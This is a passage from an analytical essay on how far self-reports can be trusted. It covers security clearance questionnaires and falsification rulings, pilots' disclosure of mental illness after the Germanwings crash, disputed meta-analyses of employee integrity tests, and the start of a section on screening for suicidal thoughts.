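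An applicant can partly make up for a false answer by making a prompt, good-faith effort to correct it before anyone confronts him with the facts. This gives someone who lied on the form a reason to tell the truth at the interview, since he doesn't know what the investigator has found. Adjudicators may also excuse an omission if a lawyer or security officer advised it and the applicant cooperated fully once he learned he had to disclose the information. They may do the same if the omission was minor or happened long ago.

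According to the new form, knowingly falsifying or concealing a material fact is also a felony under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, punishable by up to five years in prison. Agencies generally fire or disqualify people who deliberately falsify the form, and the falsification stays on their vetting record. The government promises not to use truthful answers about drugs, mental health and certain other subjects as evidence in a criminal case, but an applicant can still lose the job because of them.

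### A hospital stay left off the form

Guideline E applies only to deliberate falsehoods, so adjudicators often have to decide whether an applicant gave a false answer on purpose. One example comes from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on disputed clearances for contractors' employees. In *ISCR Case No. 18-01540*, administrative judge Ricciardello (2019) denied a clearance to a 36-year-old man who had worked for a federal contractor since 2005.

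In June 2014 he attempted suicide and then spent two weeks as a voluntary inpatient at a mental health facility. On his application in September 2015 he answered "no" when asked whether he had consulted a professional about his mental health, or been hospitalized for it, in the past seven years. The question made an exception for counseling strictly about marriage, family or grief. He said he had thought the exception covered him because he was grieving over a breakup.

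Ricciardello did not believe him. The question mentioned hospitalization, and he had been in the hospital only 15 months earlier. He had spent months on disability leave and was still taking medication for depression. He had also told an investigator about other causes of his distress, including long working hours and his father's health. In his favor, his employer already knew he had been in a mental health facility, and he had signed releases for his medical records. But he testified that "not everyone knows what happened to me" and that he felt he had a right to privacy, which sounds more like a reason to hide the stay than a misreading of the question.

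She relied mostly on dates, documents and the wording of the question. These are better evidence than a witness's manner, because people are bad at spotting lies by watching someone.

She also denied the clearance on medical grounds. In 2018 a neuropsychologist working for the government had diagnosed him with severe recurrent depression with psychotic symptoms. His former psychiatrist saw no current sign of it, but had run no new tests. The case shows that a lie can be harder to remedy than a medical concern. A favorable prognosis from a doctor the government accepts might settle the medical concern, but he can no longer correct the form before someone confronts him about it. The case doesn't show that the lie counted for more than the illness, because he would probably have been denied the clearance even if he had filled in the form honestly.

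A lie can do the most damage when the fact it hides is forgivable. Under the directive, a problem under a single guideline can be enough to deny a clearance. An applicant who lies about trying marijuana once in college could therefore lose his clearance over the lie, even though the marijuana use alone would not have disqualified him.

### Whether an unrefuted answer deserves trust

The argument for trusting applicants' answers is that liars risk more than they stand to gain, and record checks will expose some lies. If so, people with something to hide will tend to admit it, and a denial that nobody has refuted deserves some trust.

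Whether lying pays depends on the chance of getting caught, the chance of getting the clearance by telling the truth, and the punishment. Suppose a clearance is worth 1 to the applicant and an honest refusal 0. If he tells the truth, he gets the clearance with probability h, so honesty is worth h on average. If he lies, investigators catch him with probability c and he suffers a punishment of size F, so lying is worth (1 − c) − cF. Lying pays when:

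c < (1 − h) / (1 + F)

The same penalty deters lying best among applicants with the least to hide. Suppose the punishment is as bad as the clearance is good, so that F is 1. An applicant who tried marijuana years ago might have a 90% chance of a clearance if he admits it, so he gains by lying only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. An applicant whose true answer would certainly disqualify him gives up no chance of a clearance by lying, much like a pilot whose illness would ground him for good. He gains by lying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%.

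Harsher punishment deters only some lies. If F rises from 1 to 9, the disqualified applicant still gains by lying when the chance of getting caught is under 10%. An applicant who is sure that no record exists puts that chance at zero, so no punishment can deter him. A spy has even less reason to be honest, because the true answer could send him to prison for much longer than five years.

Real applicants don't do this calculation, and many would tell the truth even if lying would benefit them. The formula still shows why it matters that adjudicators can forgive old or minor conduct. If every admission led to a denial, the penalty for lying would do much less to deter it.

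Record checks expose some lies, but they don't make all the remaining answers equally trustworthy. In the first section's example, 50 of 1,000 applicants had a disqualifying fact to hide. Suppose 25 of them know a record of it exists and the other 25 know that none does. If 80% of the first group admit it, the checks expose the remaining 5. If only 20% of the second group admit it, 20 false denials remain among the 970 unrefuted denials.

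For facts with a record, these denials are now completely reliable, but the checks would have established the same facts without the applicants' help. For facts without a record, a denial lowers the probability only from 2.5% to 2.1%. An unrefuted answer is therefore most trustworthy when the agency has records to check and least needs the answer. In this example, the main benefit of the duty of candor is that 5 people admitted something that no file contained.

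Honest mistakes also make lies harder to identify. The government estimates that the new form takes about 150 minutes to complete, and it asks for many names and dates that people easily forget. If 2% of the 950 applicants with nothing disqualifying to hide leave out something that a record check then finds, the agency has 19 innocent discrepancies as well as the 5 lies. Honest applicants and liars will both say they forgot or misread the question. At a hearing, applicants must explain the facts against them, and doubt counts against them, so some people who made honest mistakes presumably lose their clearances.

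### Fewer questions about marijuana and mental health

The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire changes how much an applicant has to admit. It combines the SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive government jobs, and the White House Office of Management and Budget approved it in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) began an internal rollout in April 2026 for people updating their forms after five years and collected just over 300 questionnaires that quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council plans to use the questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027. Until then, the SF-86 also remains in use, and DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) lets contractors' employees submit either form for their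 five-year updates.

The SF-86 had asked the same questions about drugs for decades, according to ClearanceJobs' *Changes to SF-86 Drug Questions Hide a Nasty Surprise for Some Applicants* (2024). It asks about all illegal drug use in the past seven years. The new form shortens this to five years for most drugs and asks about marijuana separately, starting with the last 90 days. A "yes" leads to questions about the past five years.

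One exception is that applicants must report marijuana use while in a national security, criminal justice or public safety job, however long ago it was. Oddly, as ClearanceJobs points out, someone who legally smoked marijuana in Canada last month has to report it, but a police officer who sold marijuana six years ago while on the force does not have to report the sale.

The U.S. Government's new *Personnel Vetting Questionnaire* (2023) asks mainly about serious mental health conditions. Its version for certain public-trust jobs asks about psychiatric hospital stays and court-ordered consultations in the past five years, and whether the applicant has ever had one of seven diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Most people who have had treatment for depression or anxiety would have nothing to report. The hospital question has no exception for grief, so the contractor's employee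 would have found it harder to claim that he had misread it. Clearer questions help honest applicants avoid mistakes and make a wrong answer better evidence of a lie.

Supporters of narrower questions can argue that people will answer more truthfully if the truth does them less harm. This fits the formula above, but the government mainly gave other reasons for the changes. The Office of Personnel Management's *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2022) said the marijuana questions might improve the pool of applicants and the mental health questions might reduce the stigma of seeking treatment. It mentioned encouraging candor only for questions about associations with groups, as part of an effort to keep domestic terrorists out of government jobs. The 2023 notice of the same title, which replied to public comments, gave the same reasons. Neither notice cited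 evidence that narrower questions make people more truthful.

The drug studies described earlier give the idea some indirect support, because self-reports were generally reliable where an admission carried no penalty. But clearance applicants still face a penalty for admissions, since their answers help decide whether they get the job.

A shorter form can also reduce lying without making applicants more candid. An applicant who smoked marijuana two years ago would have had to admit it or lie on the SF-86, but he can truthfully answer "no" to the 90-day question, so the agency learns less about him.

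While both forms are in use, DCSA could test whether the new one improves candor by giving applicants one or the other at random and comparing their answers about recent drug use with hair tests. The new form already has a notice that the government may include applicants' investigations in anonymous studies of its vetting methods.

Two things may limit any improvement. First, John Berry, a security clearance lawyer, told Federal News Network that he expects intelligence agencies to still ask about older marijuana use during polygraph tests. An applicant who expects this gains little from the shorter question. Second, the form's first users already hold clearances and have to report any marijuana use since they took a national security job. Investigators can compare the new form with the old one, so an honest "yes" could expose an earlier lie.

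## Pilots, mental health disclosure and the Germanwings crash

An applicant who admits an old problem on a clearance form may still get the clearance. An airline pilot who reports a new depression usually has to stop flying at once, and may not know for months whether he can return. Aviation regulators rely on pilots to report their own illnesses, but penalize honest reports by grounding the pilots who make them.

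### What a medical examiner can find out

An airline pilot needs a Class 1 medical certificate as well as a license. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French accident investigators' final report on the Germanwings crash, describes how pilots get one in Europe. The applicant fills in a form that asks, among other things, whether he has ever had "psychological/psychiatric trouble of any sort". A doctor trained in aviation medicine then discusses the answers with him and examines him.

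The doctor can measure blood pressure and eyesight, but judges the pilot's mental health from conversation and behavior. At Lufthansa's medical center, examiners asked pilots how they felt, whether they slept well and whether they were taking medication. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells examiners that it doesn't expect them to perform a formal psychiatric examination.

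Pilots under 40 repeat the process once a year. In between, a pilot who notices that his health has declined must stop flying and consult an examiner. So for most of the year, the authority learns of a new case of depression only if the pilot reports it.

Longer psychiatric examinations might not help much. The Aerospace Medical Association advises against in-depth psychological testing of all pilots because serious mental illness is rare and hard to predict. A pilot can also pretend to be well. Most pilots who failed the tests would be harmless, as with polygraph screening to catch spies.

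Some European regulators accept a 1% yearly risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. BEA pointed out that a second pilot offers much less protection against someone who means to crash, and suggested a limit of 0.01% for that risk. It conceded that closer psychiatric checks might not reduce the risk that far.

### The co-pilot of flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

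He had reported his illness once before. In August 2008, shortly before he began flight training, he developed severe depression with suicidal thoughts. He interrupted the training that November. When he applied to renew his medical certificate in April 2009, he declared a hospital stay, and Lufthansa's medical center did not renew it. In July his psychiatrist reported that he had recovered. The center then issued a certificate with a note that it would become invalid if the depression returned. Examiners who all knew about the note renewed the certificate regularly until July 2014. The note did not require a new psychiatric assessment, and no psychiatrist took part in the renewals.

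When he fell ill again in December 2014, he had more to lose. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would pay him about €59,000 once, but nothing would replace his salary. He wrote in an email that month that the note on his certificate was making it hard to buy more insurance. The note resulted from his first honest report, so that report had increased the financial risk of making a second one.

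He did seek treatment. Several eye specialists found no physical cause for the vision problems he reported. In February 2015 a physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder and referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist, and his psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On 10 March the same physician suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash.

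The co-pilot never gave Germanwings that sick note or two others, though he did take some shorter periods of sick leave. The airline could see only the notes he chose to hand over, so they were less independent as evidence than they looked. He returned to work on 23 March and crashed the plane the next day.

None of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. They declined to speak to BEA's investigators, so BEA had to infer their reasons. It thought they probably knew he was a pilot and assumed he would stay at home. Under German law, doctors could be imprisoned for up to a year for revealing a patient's secrets. A general exception allowed anyone to act against an imminent danger, but no clear guidelines explained when a sick pilot posed such a danger.

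The investigators also suggested that the co-pilot stayed silent because he stood to lose his income and a career he had worked for, and because his illness may have impaired his judgment. Better insurance or a more lenient regulator could have reduced the risks to his income and career, but not any impairment of his judgment.

The BEA made eleven recommendations. It asked European regulators to set follow-up conditions for every pilot with a psychiatric history, and airlines to reduce the financial damage of losing a license. Other recommendations concerned antidepressants, medical confidentiality and support programs for pilots. The BEA wanted all eleven carried out together and warned that adopting only some could be counterproductive.

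### How many pilots keep quiet

Laboratory tests check pilots' answers, as they do answers about illegal drugs. BEA describes a 2003 study of 61 pilots who died in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001 and had traces of SSRIs in their bodies. SSRIs are a common type of antidepressant. Only seven of the pilots had reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and three had reported taking an SSRI. Six of the seven later told examiners that they had recovered and were no longer taking an SSRI.

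If nearly all pilots who don't take SSRIs truthfully say so, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 58/61, or 0.95, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Some of the 61 pilots may have started treatment after their last examination, in which case they didn't lie on the form. Pilots who die in accidents may also be less careful about rules than other pilots.

Between 1992 and 1997, an American medical advice service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised antidepressants. About 60% said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, and 15% said they would take it without telling the FAA. Only 25% planned to take sick leave, get treatment and return when cleared. These pilots had all cared enough about the rules to call, so the share who concealed their illness may have been higher among depressed pilots overall.

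*Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, suggests that fear for their careers may explain why pilots report less depression when they aren't anonymous. Estimates of depression in the studies it reviewed ranged from 1.9% to 12.6%. The highest came from *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016), an anonymous web survey of airline pilots. According to the review, the survey covered more than 50 countries and found that 4.1% of pilots had suicidal thoughts.

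American certification figures are far lower. In 2014 the FAA received 208,245 applications for Class 1 certificates. It granted 191 special certificates to people with depression, anxiety or certain other psychiatric conditions and refused 160 people for the same reasons, together about 0.17% of applications. The comparison is rough because some pilots apply twice a year and some mild or past conditions may not need a special certificate. Even so, concealment probably explains part of such a large gap.

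Anonymity also means that nobody can check the answers against medical files. Pilots choose whether to take part, and severely depressed pilots are probably less likely to do so, according to the review. Their absence would make 12.6% too low, but pilots with a personal interest in the subject may be more likely to take part. A questionnaire is also not a diagnosis. Responding for the Aerospace Medical Association, Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues (2017) nevertheless agreed in *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor* that researchers needed data directly from pilots.

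Other surveys asked whether pilots avoid doctors altogether. According to *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 review, William Hoffman and colleagues found that American pilots may delay medical care because they fear losing their certificates. In another of their studies, military aviators often admitted avoiding care because they feared losing their flying status. Avoiding care is more dangerous than hiding a treated illness from the examiner, because the pilot gets no treatment and no doctor learns that anything is wrong.

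### Requiring doctors to report

One alternative to relying on pilots' self-reports is to require doctors to notify the authorities about pilots who are unfit to fly, as Canada, Israel and Norway do in some cases. Under Canadian law, pilots must tell a doctor that they are pilots before an examination, and a doctor who reports in good faith is protected from legal and disciplinary action.

The Germanwings crash is the best argument for a clear duty to report. The co-pilot may have been too ill to judge his own fitness, but a doctor recognized the danger signs two weeks before the crash. Under such a duty, that doctor would have known what to do and would not have had to fear prosecution. A BEA survey found that, where the law doesn't define "imminent danger", doctors report only when the threat is obvious.

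There is also some evidence that less dramatic illnesses cause harm. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that pilots' unreported health problems played a part in at least 5% of fatal American general aviation accidents in 2015. However, general aviation is mostly private flying, and the figure covers physical as well as mental illness.

The main objection to requiring doctors to report is that pilots will stop seeing them. Suppose 100 pilots become seriously depressed. Under confidentiality, 80 see a doctor, and 20 of those also tell the authority. If doctors had to report every case, perhaps only 40 would seek help. The authority would then learn about 40 pilots instead of 20, but 60 would go untreated instead of 20. Whether flying became safer would depend on how much more dangerous an untreated pilot is than one who is secretly in treatment.

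These numbers are invented, and the real losses could be smaller. But the people most worried about their careers would be the first to stay away, and the Germanwings co-pilot might have been one of them. A duty limited to severe conditions such as psychosis would probably deter fewer pilots with ordinary depression, if they understood and trusted the limit.

### Making disclosure safer

The other remedy is to reduce what pilots lose by being honest. The best argument for it is that three-quarters of the 1,200 callers planned to keep flying without telling the FAA, at a time when taking antidepressants meant being grounded. A regulator that lets pilots fly on approved medication can at least monitor those who take it.

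Australia has allowed pilots to fly while taking antidepressants since 1987. A study compared 481 Australian certificate holders who were prescribed antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group. The antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, and the comparison group had 15 accidents and 131 lesser incidents. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few accidents, the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk, but it found no sign that treated pilots were generally unsafe.

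The risk of losing income also affects how freely people report illness. At the French electricity company EDF, a nuclear worker who becomes unfit gets another job at the same salary, and company doctors told BEA that staff felt free to report illness. At the French railway SNCF, where an unfit train driver may lose income, staff were more worried about their medical assessments. These are the impressions of company officials and doctors, but they fit what the pilots said.

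Through peer support, pilots can take a first step towards help without involving the regulator. A pilot calls a trained colleague in confidence, and the colleague can refer him to a doctor or help him return to work. The Mayday Foundation, which runs such a service for German airlines, was helping 300 to 400 pilots a year. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health but less confident about their colleagues'. If so, a colleague might notice a problem the pilot has missed.

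The pilots who flew with the Germanwings co-pilot in his last months reported no concerns, and BEA found no record that he had contacted Mayday or any other support program. Airline pilots often fly together only a few times, so they have little chance to notice gradual changes. Making disclosure safer seems most useful for the many pilots with treatable depression, while requiring doctors to report is aimed at the few who are too ill to report themselves.

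### Changes to the rules

In July 2015 a task force led by the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended support programs for pilots in a "non-punitive work environment", along with psychological evaluation of new airline pilots and random drug and alcohol tests. EU rules now require airlines to give their pilots access to a support program.

In the United States, the subject drew new attention in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to shut down a plane's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown. The FAA set up an advisory committee, which delivered its recommendations on 1 April 2024, according to Infobae's *El Senado de Estados Unidos aprueba una ley para que los pilotos* (2026).

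Up in the Sky's *Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026) cites figures from the committee's report showing that about 20% of the pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health diagnosis are initially refused a certificate, but only about 0.1% are permanently disqualified. For most people, then, the main consequence of reporting is a delay. The FAA's psychiatric review alone takes about 150 to 180 days, and the Air Line Pilots Association says that getting permission to fly on antidepressants can take more than a year.

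The 0.1% figure covers only people who reported, so it may give too much reassurance to a pilot who is afraid to come forward. Those with the worst prospects have the most reason to hide, and they would probably fare worse if they reported.

The FAA has shortened some of the waits. Pilots who changed the dose of an antidepressant could be grounded for three months, according to KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*. Under guidance updated on 18 November 2026, a pilot already cleared to take the drug who meets certain conditions can return to flying after 30 days of documented stability. The wait after stopping antidepressants fell from 90 days to 60, the figure BEA had given for the United States in 2016.

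Congress has been considering broader changes. The House passed a Mental Health in Aviation Act in September 2025, and the Senate unanimously passed an amended version on 24 September 2026. AVweb's *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* reports that the Senate bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical regulations. Within two years, the agency would have to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it had not. The bill also authorizes up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to add examiners and reduce the backlog. The House had to act again before the amended bill could become law. On 30 November, Up in the Sky reported the Senate's approval but mentioned no further House vote.

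### Whether pilots now disclose more

Seven years after the crash, many pilots were still reluctant to disclose mental health problems. For *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (2025), Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues surveyed 1,220 pilots anonymously through a pilots' union in autumn 2022. Of these, 28.3% said they would not tell their medical examiner about a mental health problem, while 54.0% said they would if their career were safe. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether disclosure had risen. What pilots say they would do may also differ from what they do when they fall ill.

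Calls to support programs are also a poor measure, because a pilot can call one without reporting anything to the regulator. Confidentiality kept BEA from finding out how well the programs worked. More declared diagnoses could mean that pilots had become more honest, or that more of them had become ill or sought treatment.

Researchers could better test whether the newer rules have made pilots more candid by repeating the study of pilots killed in accidents. In that study, only 3 of the 61 pilots who had taken SSRIs had told the FAA, at a time when admitting it meant being grounded. If pilots are now more candid, that share should be much higher.

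## Integrity tests for job applicants

Many employers use self-reports to predict applicants' future behavior, whereas aviation regulators ask pilots about illnesses they already have. An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict counterproductive work behavior, which includes theft, absenteeism, drug abuse and violence on the job.

Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, trace integrity tests to the Personnel Reaction Blank of 1948, which grew out of a delinquency scale, and the Reid Report of 1951. The Reid Report collected questions that had seemed to separate honest from dishonest people during polygraph examinations. In 1988 a federal law banned the polygraph in most American employment settings, and Schmidt and colleagues expected the ban to increase demand for questionnaires. They cite a 1985 estimate that as many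 as 5,000 companies might be testing about 5 million applicants a year.

### What the tests ask

Overt tests use direct questions about dishonesty. On a typical test, applicants might have to say how many workers take things from their employers, whether a cashier who "borrowed" $10 should lose her job, and what they themselves have stolen. The first two questions, about attitudes, rest on the assumption that people who steal tend to see theft as common and excusable.

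Personality-based tests hide their purpose. They might ask whether the applicant enjoys taking risks, used to argue with teachers or finds it hard to finish dull tasks. The two types still seem to measure much the same thing. Schmidt and colleagues report that what they have in common is most closely related to conscientiousness, followed by emotional stability and agreeableness.

Some job applicants admit to theft, and one likely reason is that people judge what is normal by their own conduct. An applicant who takes office supplies and thinks everybody does may expect that denying any theft would look like a lie, so he admits to a little. Applicants find it harder to tell which answer the employer wants on attitude questions, because someone who would forgive a cashier for stealing may think that forgiving her is the decent answer.

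### Two reviews with different results

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). Their main estimate was a correlation of .41 between applicants' test scores and supervisors' later ratings of their job performance. They show how they reached this estimate in a longer version, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), written for a Defense Department center that studies personnel security.

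In 23 sets of results covering 6,674 applicants, the average correlation was only .25. The researchers then corrected it for two problems. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this noise weakens any correlation with their ratings. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the outcome measure)

The reliability of the ratings was about .52, and correcting for this raised the correlation between test scores and ratings from .25 to .35. Range restriction also weakens the correlation, because researchers can get ratings only for people the employer hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Correcting for this as well raised the estimate to .41.

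*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies and got much lower figures. The table shows corrected correlations from both teams.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | .58 | .42 |
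| Misconduct according to other sources | .32 | .11 for other people's reports, .15 for employee records |

Only the figures from Ones and colleagues are corrected for range restriction. This explains little of the difference, since the same correction would raise the later team's .15 for job performance to only .18.

Both teams found that test scores correlated much more strongly with people's own reports of misconduct than with any other evidence of it. Suppose test scores and misconduct both follow bell curves, and an employer rejects the half of applicants with the worse scores. At a correlation of .42, about 64% of the rejected applicants would belong to the worse-behaved half. At .15, about 55% would, compared with 50% if the employer rejected applicants at random.

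### The argument over the reviews

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that the correlation with job performance was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by others. Publishers have a commercial reason to leave out disappointing results. But in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), Ones and her co-authors replied that the gap could have causes other than bias. Their 1992 report had found almost no relation (−.02) between the size of a correlation and whether the study was published. This is only weak evidence against bias by test publishers, because they may also have produced many of the published studies.

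Ones and colleagues also objected that the new review used only part of the available data, counted some scales that were not integrity tests, and did not analyze several features of the studies together. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, complained of coding errors and thought the review should have included other kinds of evidence, such as laboratory studies and studies of whole workplaces. The second complaint is weaker, because the 1992 report had said that a fall in a company's losses after it introduces a test is not convincing evidence on its own that the test works in hiring.

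In their reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues said that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their standards. They had excluded studies that compared test scores with polygraph results, where corrected correlations reached .80. A correlation that high is unsurprising if the test's questions came from polygraph examinations, and it doesn't show that the test predicts theft.

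Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to explain why the two teams' meta-analyses disagreed. They focused on studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and measured outcomes without relying on self-reports. They concluded that neither the exclusion rules nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain the conflict, and that chance differences between the sets of studies probably didn't either. They could not find the cause because neither team had fully documented the individual results it used.

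### Why admissions and records give different answers

The gap between .42 and .15 may arise because self-report inflates the higher figure. People who readily admit faults will do so on both the test and a later questionnaire about misconduct. If the true correlation were .15, and a general readiness to admit faults correlated about .52 with both the test and the questionnaire, that readiness would add .52 × .52, or .27, and produce the .42. The two can also overlap more directly, because some overt tests include questions about past theft that the later questionnaire may repeat.

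The other explanation is that records miss most misconduct, as they do with crime. Suppose the tests correlate .42 with theft, 30% of employees steal, and the company catches a random one in six of them. The files then list 5% of employees as thieves and miss the other 25% who steal. The correlation between the tests and the files would be only about .15, even though the tests predicted theft as well as the self-reports suggested.

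The usual correction for unreliable outcomes may not fix this. Ones and colleagues found that overt tests given to applicants correlated only .13 with theft detected later. They calculated that even if the reliability of theft records were as low as .30, the estimate would rise only to .20, and concluded that poor records were unlikely to fully explain the low correlation. But in the example where the company catches one thief in six, the equivalent reliability is about .12, which would raise their estimate to about .31. How much poor records lower the correlation therefore depends on the detection rate, which is unknown.

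Supervisors and coworkers can see lateness or bad temper that never gets recorded, so if missing records were the main problem, their reports should correlate with test scores more strongly than the records do. In the 2012 review, they correlated slightly less strongly (.11 against .15). This is weak evidence that self-report inflates the .42, since colleagues also miss a lot and may be describing different behavior.

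Timing makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the 1992 report, every study that used admissions collected them at about the same time as the test. Those studies show that people who give dishonest-looking answers also admit to past misconduct, but they don't show that the test predicts later misconduct. Among employees, the corrected correlation between overt tests and admissions of broad misconduct was .99, as if the two questionnaires measured the same thing. But the correlation was still .94 when the evidence of misconduct came from other sources, so using self-reports for both measures can't be the only thing inflating these results. When researchers tested applicants and tracked their later behavior, the correlation with externally measured misconduct was .39.

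A better study would measure misconduct without relying on employees to admit it or on someone happening to notice it. An employer could give the test to all applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and later audit randomly chosen tills and stockrooms. The researchers would also collect company records and confidential self-reports from the same employees. A correlation of about .15 between the test and the audits would mean that self-reports overstate the test's accuracy, while a correlation of about .42 would mean that company records understate it.

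Drug use would be easier to study this way, because a company can test every new employee's hair or urine. Schmidt and colleagues pooled studies of how well integrity tests identify drug and alcohol abuse, but those studies compared integrity test scores with what people admitted.

### Applicants who fake

Applicants have more reason than employees to give flattering answers, and the results suggest they do. Schmidt and colleagues found that integrity tests correlated .34 to .51 with admitted drug or alcohol abuse among students and employees, but only .21 with admitted drug abuse among job applicants. The 1992 report found that the correlation with admissions of broad misconduct was also lower among applicants (.46) than among employees (.99), and attributed the difference to distorted answers. These comparisons don't show how far applicants raise their test scores, because applicants may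 also distort their answers about misconduct.

Ones and colleagues nevertheless argued that faking does not ruin the tests, since applicants' scores still predicted supervisors' ratings and later misconduct. This is good evidence that the scores have some value, but a test can correlate fairly well with such outcomes overall and still be misleading about the people with the best scores.

Suppose 40 of 200 applicants would steal if hired. Thirty of them answer frankly and get low scores, while the other 10 fake their answers and get high scores. Of the 160 honest applicants, 20 get high scores and 140 get middling ones. If low, middling and high scores count as −1, 0 and 1, scores correlate .46 with honesty. Yet 10 of the 30 high scorers (33%) would steal, compared with 20% of all applicants, so an employer who hired only high scorers would do worse than one who hired at random. Rejecting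 only the 30 low scorers would reduce the share who would steal to about 6% among the remaining applicants. Where faking is common, the tests may be safer for rejecting the worst scorers than for choosing the best.

Researchers still disagree about how easy the tests are to fake. Harris and colleagues complained that the 2012 review gave an incomplete account of how well the tests resist faking. In *Rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic* (2023), Barrett and Doverspike, who have long worked on hiring for police and fire departments, say that people can easily fake self-report personality tests and can learn to score well on them.

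### What the tests add to other information

Integrity tests seem to have almost no relation to mental ability, so in principle they should add a lot to an ability test. When two predictors are uncorrelated, the formula from the first section shortens to:

R = √(r₁² + r₂²)

Ones and colleagues combined a correlation of .51 for ability with their .41 for integrity and got a joint correlation of .65 for jobs of medium complexity. They projected this figure from separate studies, and the estimates of both correlations have since changed.

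Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. Researchers took the usual correction from studies of applicants but also applied it to studies of current employees, where range restriction is usually small. The revised validity estimate for ability tests was .31, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) lists a newer estimate of .23.

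The revised figure for integrity tests was also .31, but it averages two conflicting results. Sackett and colleagues raised the 1993 estimate from .41 to .44 because they thought its correction was too small, then combined it with .18 from the 2012 review. They also found that results varied widely between settings, and that about one setting in ten was likely to have a correlation below .05.

If ability tests correlate at .23 with job performance and integrity tests at .31, the combined correlation is about .39. If the figure for integrity tests is .18, the combined correlation is only .29, so the value of adding the test depends on the dispute that Sackett and Schmitt could not resolve. All these estimates concern job performance, not misconduct, and they may be too low. According to *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, Foster and colleagues argued in 2024 that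 common selection tests predict performance much better if one counts only the part of a supervisor's rating that reflects the employee.

Barrett and Doverspike found no peer-reviewed study from the past 40 years that followed applicants and showed that adding an integrity test to an ability test both improved prediction and reduced racial or other group differences in hiring. Requiring both results is stricter than requiring better prediction alone. They also suspect that police and fire departments would learn little from an integrity test that they don't already learn from the polygraph and the MMPI.

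The projection by Ones and colleagues covered ability tests but not background checks, which may overlap more with an integrity test than ability tests do. An integrity test would probably add most for applicants too young to have much of a record, provided they answer frankly.

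## What asking about suicidal thoughts predicts

Integrity tests include questions about attitudes to theft because few applicants would admit that they plan to steal, but clinicians who worry about a patient's safety can ask about suicide directly. Many clinicians treat an expression of suicidal thoughts as the most important warning sign. People who express such thoughts are more likely to die by suicide, but suicide is so rare that the great majority of them do not. More than half of the people who die by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts.

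### Thoughts, plans, intent and attempts

Suicidal thoughts, which clinicians call suicidal ideation, range from a passing wish to be dead to a constant preoccupation with ending one's life. A plan is a decision about how or when to act. Intent is how firmly the person means to act, and an attempt is an act done with at least some wish to die. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. *Suicidal ideation and subsequent completed suicide in both psychiatric and non-psychiatric populations* (Hubers, Moaddine and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that almost 10% of people have such thoughts at some point in their lives.

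Clinicians usually ask first about the wish to be dead, then about plans, intent, past attempts and whether the person has the means to act. In *Health Professionals Facing Suicidal Patients*, 70% to 84% of the professionals surveyed said they would probably ask a suicidal patient the most important of these questions.

Many clinics also use a written question, item 9 of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, choosing one of four answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". The item doesn't distinguish a wish to be dead from a thought of self-harm, and it doesn't cover plans or intent.

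### Many false alarms and many missed deaths

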